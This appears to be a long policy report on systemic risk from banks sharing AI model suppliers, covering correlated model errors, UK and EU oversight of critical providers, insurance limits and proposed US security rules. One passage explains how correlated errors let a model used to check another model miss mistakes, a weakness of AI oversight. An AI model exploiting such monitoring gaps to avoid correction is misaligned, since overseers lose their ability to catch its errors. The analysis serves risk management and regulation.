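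In experiments, systems trained on the same data were consistently more likely to fail the same people. Results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed and depended heavily on how developers had adapted it. Two banks that use one supplier's model may therefore make quite different errors if they adapt it differently.

Nor can a group of deployers remove a shared risk by growing. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, model many AI agents that run on one supplier's model. A standard formula captures the main point. If N agents have equally variable losses, and any two of them have losses with correlation ρ, then the variance of the average loss, relative to that of a single agent, is

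ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

With ρ at 0.2, the figure is 0.28 for ten agents and 0.2008 for a thousand, and it can never fall below 0.2. Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar limit for the average loss in the worst cases. They also note that a shared model is an attractive target, since the cost of finding one flaw may stay the same while the number of victims grows. Their numbers are illustrative, and they describe fitting the theory to real data as the main open problem.

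### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If a bank fears its supplier's errors, it could ask models from three suppliers and accept the majority answer. Suppose that each model errs on 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two models err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If a bank takes the majority answer from three models that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, its error rate falls to 2.8 per cent. If the three models always err on the same questions, the rate stays at 10 per cent, and the bank has paid for two extra models without improving accuracy. If half of each model's errors are common to all three and the rest are independent, the rate is about 5.8 per cent.

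The best-known measurement, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), suggests that the errors of real models are far from independent. It compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

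Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors, which supports buying from a second supplier. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed, and a deployer that wants a capable fallback will usually choose among those models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, using a measure that allows for the overlap expected from accuracy alone.

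The 60 per cent figure matters most to a deployer that uses one model to check another. Suppose two models each get 10 per cent of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent and random, both are wrong on 1 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 0.3 per cent, so the check misses those errors. If instead both are wrong on 5 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases, the check misses errors on 3 per cent of questions, about nine times as many.

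Some of this similarity may come from the tests. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimates that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contain errors, such as a wrong answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly can be marked as making the same mistake. This probably exaggerates the correlation most for the most accurate models, since faulty questions make up more of their apparent errors. The studies also cover models from 2025 and earlier, and leaderboard results are a poor substitute for testing on a bank's own questions. A bank can measure the overlap itself by giving both models a few hundred past cases with known answers and counting how often they give the same wrong answer.

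Competition between suppliers may not remove the shared errors either. Connor Toups and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. For some people, every system on the market gave the wrong result. When a supplier improved its system, most of the benefit went to people whom a rival's system had already classified correctly.

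### Fixes spread as fast as faults

The best argument for a shared model is that its supplier can repair it for everyone at once. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Three days later it began to withdraw the update, and users did not have to do anything (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). If thousands of companies had been running their own copies of the faulty model, each would have had to learn of the problem and install a replacement, and some would never have done so.

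The same reasoning counts against using open-weight models as a permanent replacement. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the old one. A deployer with an open-weight fallback has to watch for security problems itself, including in the software that runs the model, even if it uses the model only a few days a year.

But a supplier that can repair every copy of a model in an afternoon can also break them all that quickly, as Microsoft did with GPT-5.2. Releasing changes gradually reduces the danger if the early stages are large enough and somebody is watching the right signals. It also slows down repairs, so suppliers need a faster procedure for reversing a change than for making one. In March, Microsoft worked on a new fix for three hours before deciding that going back to the old version would be quicker, and the reversal then took almost 15 hours.

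Deployers can protect themselves a little by asking for a fixed version of a model where the supplier offers one. This gives them time to test a new version before adopting it, though they go without its improvements until then. A fixed version would not have protected them from Anthropic's misdirected requests, because the fault was in the servers, not the model.

### Which failures a second supplier covers

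The table compares three kinds of fallback. It assumes that the deployer has tested the fallback and that the fallback has enough capacity.

| Failure | Second supplier on the same cloud | Second supplier on a separate cloud | Open-weight model on the deployer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own faulty update | Good protection | Good protection | Good protection |
| Failure of the shared cloud or network | Little protection | Good protection | Good protection |
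| US order restricting several American suppliers | Little protection | Little protection if the second supplier is American | Good protection while the model remains legal to use |
| Gradual loss of quality at one supplier | Good protection if the deployer notices | Good protection if the deployer notices | Good protection if the deployer notices |
| Wrong answer that several models share | Little protection | Little protection | Little protection |

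A second supplier on a separate cloud is probably enough for a deployer that mainly fears ordinary outages. An open-weight model adds the most protection when a government order is a serious concern, as it was for Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

None of the three does much about shared wrong answers, so a deployer needs checks that do not depend on another language model. Software can compare a stated balance with the bank's own records, and fixed rules can block refunds above a set amount. Staff can also read a random sample of answers. If a fault affects 2 per cent of answers, staff who read 200 a day have about a 98 per cent chance of seeing a bad answer on the first day.

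## How financial regulators and insurers treat shared AI suppliers

Finance has gone further than most industries in regulating providers that many firms share. In Britain and the EU, banks and insurers must follow binding rules when they use outside technology, and authorities can oversee the most important providers directly. So far they have used this power on cloud, data and payment companies, but not on any company whose main business is developing AI models.

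### Britain's critical third parties

Parliament created the British regime in 2023. The Treasury, the finance ministry, decides which companies are critical third parties. It usually acts on a recommendation from the Bank of England, its banking supervisor the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), though it doesn't need one. According to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*, the test is whether disruption to a company's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The law requires the Treasury to consider how far firms' essential activities depend on the service and how many firms use it.

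The UK's first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists the designated companies, which sell the cloud services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in Britain. According to The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle 'critical'* (2026), the Treasury estimated that about two thirds of UK firms relied on the same few providers.

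On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list of critical third parties (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock is on the list for its investment software. Form3, which supplies payment technology, is far smaller than Amazon, so a company doesn't have to be very large to be designated.

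A designated company must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* compares to the high-level principles that bind financial firms themselves. They include acting with integrity and dealing openly with the regulators. More detailed requirements cover matters such as cyber security, changes to systems, supply chains and the orderly ending of a service. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (2026) lists the main practical duties:

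- test the service against disruption scenarios
- report incidents in stages, to the regulators and to the firms affected
- assess its own compliance
- undergo reviews by outside experts when the regulators require them

The voluntary British code for AI security also asks suppliers for a tested recovery plan, but no authority checks that they have one. In finance, regulators can demand evidence of a tested plan and make rules for a particular company.

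The regulators' sanctions are weaker than their powers to investigate. They cannot fine a critical third party, but they can criticise it publicly and, as a last resort, restrict or stop its sales to financial firms. Like the European Commission's power to withdraw a model, this last resort is a weak threat against a provider that is hard to replace.

British banks remain responsible for keeping their own services running, whether or not the Treasury has designated their supplier. Under separate rules, a bank must decide how long each of its important services could be down before the harm became intolerable, and show that it can recover within that time. If it allows 24 hours for fraud checks but would need six weeks to replace the model behind them, it needs a fallback supplier or a way to do the checks without the model.

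### The EU's list of 19

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Under it, the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets jointly choose the critical technology providers to the financial sector, based partly on how hard each would be to replace. In November 2025 they named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). The list also includes Bloomberg, IBM, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*.

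DORA also requires every financial firm to keep a register of its technology contracts, including the subcontractors behind its important services, and to give the register to its supervisor. An authority with all the registers could find supplier concentration that no single bank can see. How much it could find depends on whether vendors tell banks which model they use.

The EU authorities can demand documents from a critical provider, inspect it and recommend changes. The provider may reject a recommendation if it explains why. National supervisors can then warn banks and, as a last resort, make them stop using the service. A provider that refuses to hand over information or admit inspectors faces a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily turnover, for at most six months. This penalty does not apply to a provider that cooperates with inspectors but ignores their recommendations.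 For a provider with $20 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum is about $550,000 a day, or roughly $100 million in all.

### Model companies and the two lists

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine companies on the British list. The EU list still had 19 names in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026), and does not appear to have added a model company since. Google is a partial exception, because it develops frontier models and its cloud business is on both lists. But the British regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and the Treasury's notice does not specify whether these include access to Google's models.

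The House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate the AI and cloud providers it considered critical. According to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026), the committee welcomed the four cloud designations in July but said the government might also need to consider specific AI companies and should watch this closely.

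The authorities have neither promised this nor ruled it out. The minister responsible told the committee in July that she expected further designations, as Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) records. By November the Treasury was also saying that the total should remain small. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". In October the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the committee that his priority was to use existing powers fully, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA also plans to apply its major incident reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses. Financial firms will make those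 reports, so the FCA will learn of a supplier's fault only if a firm notices it.

The Treasury can already designate a model company without a new law. Outside finance, the government in October proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

### When a cloud provider hosts another company's model

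If a bank buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, its contract is with a designated company, but Anthropic, which owns the model, is not designated. Amazon has to keep its own service resilient, report incidents and manage the risks in its supply chain. The regulators could ask Amazon what it would do if Anthropic withdrew a model. They could not use the regime to make Anthropic answer the same question, or to set conditions on how Anthropic trains, changes or retires its models. If the bank buys directly from Anthropic, the regime covers neither party to the contract.

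The duties leave out much of what happened in the events of 2025 and 2026. The table applies them to each event as if they had been in force at the time.

| Event | Would a designated cloud provider's duties have covered it? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's faulty update to GPT-5.2 on Azure | Yes, if the regulators counted the AI service as systemic |
| Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025 | Mostly not, as the fault was in Anthropic's own routing |
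| US order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models | Planning and communication only, as no cloud provider could restore the models |
| Contractors' use of Mythos Preview | No |
| Wrong answers that several models share | No |

The security of model weights also falls largely outside the regime. Cloud providers must defend their systems, which helps protect any weights stored there. But the regulators' oversight is limited to "the resilience of the services" that firms receive, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), and stealing a model does not interrupt those services.

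Model updates are another gap in the regime. It requires a designated cloud provider to manage its own changes carefully, but the developer decides when the model changes. The Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a group of firms and experts that the Bank of England co-chairs, discussed how little control financial firms have over vendors' changes, which often come at short notice. Its members saw these dependencies as a potential source of correlated risk.

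### How dependent banks are

The best British evidence comes from the fourth survey of AI by the Bank of England and the FCA, published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the full questionnaire, and most of the detailed findings come from them. The table compares the survey's results with those of the 2024 survey, using figures from Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) and the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

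| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality AI systems from third parties | 35% | 53% |
| Systems rated high materiality | 16% | 7% |
| Top three cloud providers' share of provider relationships | 73% | 79% |
| Top three model providers' share of provider relationships | 44% | 54% |

Some of the change may reflect differences in the respondents and questions between the two years. The 2026 figure for models also includes companies that sell access through an API, which may not match the 2024 category exactly. The number of relationships is also a weak measure of dependence. But the three largest model companies clearly have a smaller share of these relationships than the three largest clouds, and firms called many of their cloud relationships both highly critical and hard to replace. Only a minority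 had tested their plans for leaving.

Firms also know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. Seventy-seven per cent relied on deep technical understanding of the AI they had built, against 24 per cent for third-party AI. For their most important third-party systems, 81 per cent relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. A compulsory duty on suppliers would add most for third-party systems, where the banks' own checks are weakest.

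OpenAI has the broadest reach worldwide. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76 per cent of industry respondents used its models, 57 per cent used Google's and 35 per cent used Anthropic's, so many firms used more than one supplier. Evident, a company that tracks AI at banks, found that OpenAI's share of AI use cases at the 50 largest banks fell from a half to a third in a year. The largest banks are therefore less dependent on one company than they were. This is compatible with the British figures, because the market leader's share can fall while the combined share of the top three rises.

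The European Central Bank (ECB) published *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* on 18 November 2026. It combines surveys with evidence from banks and investment funds, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The researchers mainly warn that institutions sharing a provider can be exposed to the same risk even when they use AI for different purposes, such as credit scoring and fraud detection. They want stronger oversight of critical providers and better data on who uses AI for what. They also caution that the surveys use different definitions and cannot be compared directly. The paper is therefore better evidence that the risk exists than of its size.

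About a fifth of the cyber incidents that the ECB examined at euro zone banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began at outside providers, according to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). Malicious attacks accounted for a relatively small share. These figures cover technology providers in general, so they do not show how often an AI model was the cause.

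### Is it too early to designate a model supplier?

The case for waiting is fairly good on today's evidence. Only about 7 per cent of the AI systems in the British survey were highly material, and third parties supplied 53 per cent of those, so roughly 4 per cent of all reported systems were both highly material and supplied by third parties. Most AI agents recommended actions to staff, and only 2 per cent of respondents had agents with broad autonomy. *EZB/Lagarde* (Bentzien, 2026) reports that Christine Lagarde, the president of the ECB, said the June cut-off of Anthropic's models passed without visible disruption to the financial system. It would be hard to argue that one model company's failure could have threatened financial stability that month.

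Lagarde herself was more concerned, warning that a loss of access could be a massive threat if nearly every institution relied on a few models to adjust its trading strategies or find weaknesses in its own systems. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. Among the British respondents, 40 per cent rated critical third-party dependencies a high or severe concern, and 63 per cent expected to do so within one to three years.

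The regime has also been slow. Parliament passed the law in June 2023, the regulators published their final rules in November 2024, and the first designations took effect in July 2026. A second round took only four months more, so the next company would not have to wait three years. But the regulators have much less experience of testing model suppliers than of testing data centres. They could start learning now by asking one or two model suppliers to join the cloud providers' exercises voluntarily. EU law lets a provider request designation, but a model company that did so would face inspections that its rivals avoid.

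### Why insurers dislike a shared model

Insurers can cover one company's losses because most of their other customers don't make claims in the same year. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing £100,000 through an AI failure. Expected claims are £10 million a year. If the failures are independent, claims will exceed £13 million only about once in several hundred years, so the insurer needs only a modest reserve.

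Now suppose that all 10,000 use the same model and fail together. The expected cost is still £10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1 billion in the other. It must have that £1 billion available at all times. If investors want an extra 10 per cent a year for putting the money at risk, this costs about £100 million a year, or £10,000 per customer, when the expected loss per customer is only £1,000. Few customers would pay that. Selling to more customers does little to help when most of them rely on the same few suppliers.

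In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which specialises in insuring cloud outages, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent of it. The estimated share was low because large companies bear the first part of a loss themselves and their policies often had low limits for supplier failures.

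Insurers have since begun to treat AI separately. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at the time. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a supplier's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

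Other limits are older and were not written with AI in mind. Many cyber policies pay for lost business only after a waiting period, often eight hours or more. Three of the five outages described earlier, including the Cloudflare failure that took down ChatGPT's website, lasted less than eight hours. Policies also often exclude losses from government action, so a deployer might have recovered nothing for the 18 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed cyberattacks from standalone cyber policies.

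An insurer can protect itself by capping its total payout for one event, but its customers must then share the capped amount. If the insurer in the example sets the cap at £50 million, each customer receives £5,000 towards a loss of £100,000. To set a sensible cap, the insurer must also know which model each customer's software uses, and many customers don't know that themselves.

Some insurers sell cover for AI errors. Since 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's have backed policies from the start-up Armilla that can pay out when a model performs worse than it did at the outset. This cover suits gradual decline at one deployer. But a supplier that degrades its model does so for all its customers, so the insurer would have to limit how many policies depend on any one model. The insurer should also check whether it uses the same model to process claims, because it could lose its claims service just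 as the claims arrive.

Private insurance is therefore a weak substitute for regulation here. Insurers can reward a deployer for keeping a fallback, since that reduces the deployer's own loss, but they are withdrawing cover for the shared failures that worry regulators most. Exclusions at least give deployers a reason to prepare, because deployers can see that they will bear these losses themselves.

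### Supervision without more suppliers

A fair criticism of these rules is that they make large providers safer without making anyone less dependent on them. Banks have the same choice of clouds after the British designations as before. Supervision might even strengthen the largest providers, because a cautious bank may prefer one that the Bank of England oversees. The British rules forbid a designated company to present its status as official approval, but a bank's risk committee may still see it that way. The rise in the top three clouds' share of relationships from 73 to 79 per cent between the surveys is poor evidence against the regime, because no company was designated until July 2026.

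techUK, a trade association whose members include the large cloud providers, prefers competition to ownership. Its November paper argues that financial firms "don't need to own the tech stack to be sovereign" and asks for more choice and more flexible purchasing, as Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) also reports. Lagarde goes further and wants Europe to develop AI of its own, so that access does not depend on a switch that somebody operates elsewhere. Her proposal would address the risk of an American order, which designation cannot remove. It would also take years and a great deal of money.

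The ECB noted in November that large providers often have privileged access to the frontier models that are best at cyber defence, and the expertise to use them, so outsourcing to them can make a bank more resilient even though it creates a dependency outside the EU. A bank that moved to a small European provider to reduce concentration might be easier to hack.

Supervisors could also have all the large banks practise switching to their fallback suppliers at once, which competition cannot bring about. They could require designated providers to take part. Today that power covers the cloud providers, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have to consent.

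More choice of suppliers helps only if customers can switch between them. The EU's Data Act is due to ban fees for switching between cloud providers from January 2027. A bank could then move its data without a charge, but adapting its AI systems to a new model would probably cost more than those fees.

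## How other industries moved to compulsory security rules, and the proposals for AI

Banks already had supervisors when authorities began to write rules for their technology providers. Several other American industries had much less security oversight and started roughly where AI suppliers are now. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined these industries for ideas that rules for AI suppliers might borrow. Governments and industry bodies had stepped in because they doubted that the market alone would produce enough security.

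### Nuclear, chemical and health care rules

| | Nuclear power | Chemical plants | Health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Department of Homeland Security | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Type of rule | Safeguards required for an operating licence | 18 security goals, which each site plans how to meet | A few fixed rules, with other measures depending on risk |
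| Checks | Reports of security events, with inspections aimed at repeated or serious ones | Official review of each site's security plan | Random audits, complaints and reports of data breaches |
| Sanctions and remedies | Fines, published violations, loss of licence | Plans to fix faults by a deadline | Fines, a public list of large breaches, prison in the worst cases |

The nuclear regulator has the most power, because nobody may run a plant without a licence. It rarely has to stop a plant from running. Mitch and colleagues found that in most of the industries, regulators reserved punishment for serious, repeated or wilful violations and otherwise told companies to fix the problem.

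The chemical rules gave companies more freedom. A university that kept dangerous chemicals in one building could control access to that building instead of fencing the whole campus. But flexible rules need expert reviewers and regular updates, and a government audit found that the department had not revised its cybersecurity guidance for the programme in more than a decade. The law behind the programme expired in 2023, so officials can no longer enforce the rules.

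In health care, the regulator has had too few staff. The privacy law HIPAA covers more than a million organisations. The number of investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, at one point to 60, or more than 16,000 organisations per investigator. In the early years the regulator relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began to audit a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

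Mitch and colleagues could not tell which approach produces the best security, because companies publish little about how secure they are. They had better evidence on compliance, which showed most clearly that companies are less likely to follow the rules when no independent party checks.

### Defence contractors that certified themselves

Since the end of 2017, American defence contracts have required companies that hold sensitive but unclassified military information to meet NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. At first, companies assessed their own compliance. In July 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that some contractors in an audited sample had no multifactor login, which RAND's scale for AI suppliers includes even at SL1. Others handled software flaws badly or protected the military's information poorly.

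A rough calculation shows why self-certification failed. Suppose the requirements cost a contractor $200,000 a year, the contract earns it $1 million a year, and the chance of a check is 5 per cent. Skipping the work saves $200,000 and carries an expected loss of $50,000. Compliance would pay for itself only if the chance of a check exceeded 20 per cent. The calculation ignores honesty and the penalties for fraud, but it shows why a contractor short of money might put off the work.

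The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Many contractors now need an independent assessor's approval to win a contract, so they are almost certain to be checked. The Pentagon published the programme's final rule in October 2024 and began including the requirement in contracts in November 2025, almost eight years after the original deadline.

No reliable figures compare compliance before and after the change, because the 2019 audits covered only a sample and outside certification is too new to have produced a comparable rate. The audits did find basic failures that signed statements had hidden. This matters for AI because most of what outsiders know about suppliers' weight security comes from the suppliers themselves.

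The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, or $35,000 a year. That is 3.5 per cent of revenue for a firm with $1 million of defence work, and almost nothing for a large one. The estimate excludes the cost of the security measures themselves, on the grounds that contractors were already supposed to have them.

### Electricity after two blackouts

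In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without electricity. The utilities responded by founding a council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write voluntary standards. Some companies did not fully follow the standards, and NERC could not enforce them. It eventually asked Congress for the power to do so.

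The blackout of August 2003 affected about 50 million people. Investigators found that an Ohio utility had let trees grow into its power lines and had broken several of the electricity industry's voluntary standards. Their first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory, which Congress did in a 2005 law. The first 83 standards became enforceable in June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

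The electricity industry still writes the grid's cybersecurity standards, but a federal commission has to approve them and can enforce them. The European code of practice for AI is similar in that suppliers advised on the text and a law backs it. Both arrangements can produce incomplete standards. A 2019 government review found that the grid's standards did not cover everything in a leading framework of good practice.

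Compliance rates from before 2007 would be a poor baseline, because NERC could not compel utilities to follow its standards. Later failures better show the limits of compulsory rules, which protect only against the problems they cover. In 2011 cold weather shut down power plants in Texas, and federal officials recommended that owners protect them against frost. That advice stayed voluntary, although the rest of the system was compulsory by then. In February 2021 the plants froze again and millions of Texans lost power, after which the standards began to cover cold weather.

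### What compulsion costs

Detailed rules can lead companies to do only what the rules list. Security experts told Mitch and colleagues that organisations may treat compliance as box-ticking and assume they are safe once they have finished. But a security manager who works under the detailed rules for classified information liked them because they left no doubt about what to do.

Inspectors can also fail. Researchers tested the scanning tools used to certify payment-card security and found that some missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, became so slow that some agencies used services it had not approved.

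The defence security rules hurt small companies most. Many firms with fewer than 50 employees told officials that the rules kept them out of government work, and some stopped seeking it. That loss is acceptable if thousands of contractors remain. But a handful of AI suppliers already take most of the spending, so a rule that drove out two or three smaller ones would leave deployers with fewer fallback suppliers.

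### RAND's four models for AI

Mitch and colleagues designed three sets of binding rules for AI suppliers and described a fourth approach that has no binding rules. The ratings in the table are theirs.

| Model | Who has to take part | Expected security | Burden on suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
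| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low |

Under the first model, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would sort developers by the computing power used for their models. The top tier, above 10²⁶ operations, would need a security plan that could stop attacks by states, and government hackers would test it. Suppliers would report serious security incidents within 72 hours. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2 per cent of yearly revenue. A supplier with $20 billion in yearly revenue would reach the $400 million limit after 78 days.

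The regulator could also stop a supplier from training new models until the supplier had fixed a serious problem. This threat is much more credible than the threat of a sales ban, because deployers could keep using the models they already have.

The second model works through government purchasing, much like the defence rules. Its requirements rise with the sensitivity of the data, up to the equivalent of SL5 for secret material. Since SL5 may not yet be achievable, probably no supplier would qualify for the top tier for now. The model also depends on suppliers wanting federal customers. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 showed that a large supplier may accept losing some of them.

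In the third model, suppliers would found a body that writes standards, accredits auditors and publishes a list of certified companies. Joining would be optional, but members would have to accept its rulings. The nuclear industry has a similar body. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* describes how American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They had learned that one company's failure could turn the public against all of them. But the institute works alongside a regulator that can close a plant. An AI body would have no such authority behind it. Its strongest sanction would be to publish a member's failures, which might discourage suppliers from joining.

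The fourth model is closest to current federal practice. The government would help with standards, intelligence about attackers, staff vetting and test attacks, but suppliers would decide what to do. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that by May 2026 every major American supplier had agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine models before release. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments. The September accord adds auditors, but no outside body can penalise a supplier that ignores them.

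### Three state laws

The binding American rules so far come from the states. California's SB 53 is in force, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The three are very similar, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), except that Illinois also requires an audit. Large developers must report serious incidents to the state and publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights. None of the laws sets a security level or requires a supplier to keep its service running.

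Illinois was the first state to require suppliers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether a supplier complies with the law, so a supplier with a modest framework could pass. The reporting duty starts on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The first audits will therefore come after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI might plausibly automate the work of large research teams.

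The fines are small for a large supplier. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A supplier with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The EU could fine the same supplier $600 million.

Still, the three laws have effects far outside the states that passed them. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that these states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, and a supplier is unlikely to run a separate, less secure operation for the rest of the country. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the laws as a national standard in practice.

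A California state report in November proposed compulsory security standards and licensed verifiers who would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). State officials could also immediately halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat, and the supplier could challenge the order in court afterwards. The legislature would have to approve these measures. If it did, one more government could cut deployers off from a model without notice.

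### Proposals in Washington

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It turns one part of their broader draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and the bill's status as in committee. If the House and Senate do not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

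The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to publish and follow a framework that covers cybersecurity for unpublished weights, and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor and the developer could have no financial interest in each other. Theft of weights or unauthorised access to them would count as a critical safety incident, but an outage would not.

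The act doesn't name a security level, but a new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days. That official could include SL3 in those requirements without new legislation.

The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also be checked by licensed verifiers. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. This is a sensible response to the payment-card problem, where a careless scanning company could keep issuing certificates. But the verifiers would have to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

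Anthropic has circulated its own bill. It would make large developers test their models, publish safety plans and admit registered evaluators, who would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger within 72 hours. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft that would override some state laws. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model.

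That limit would probably have prevented the order of June 2026, which cut customers off from Fable 5 within hours. Deployers would gain the hearing they lacked that evening. But Anthropic was the target of the June order, and a judge might need days to assess a danger that was growing by the hour. The threshold is also very high, since no disclosed incident has caused close to that much harm.

A stricter plan appeared in November. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies and the national laboratories publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards at each level. The scale is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Federal examiners would work inside the leading suppliers with full access and check protection against both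 theft and misuse. METR's staff at Anthropic have comparable access but no public authority. Companies that sell AI for high-risk military work could be liable if they knowingly hid serious dangers. The plan is not a bill and does not address outages.

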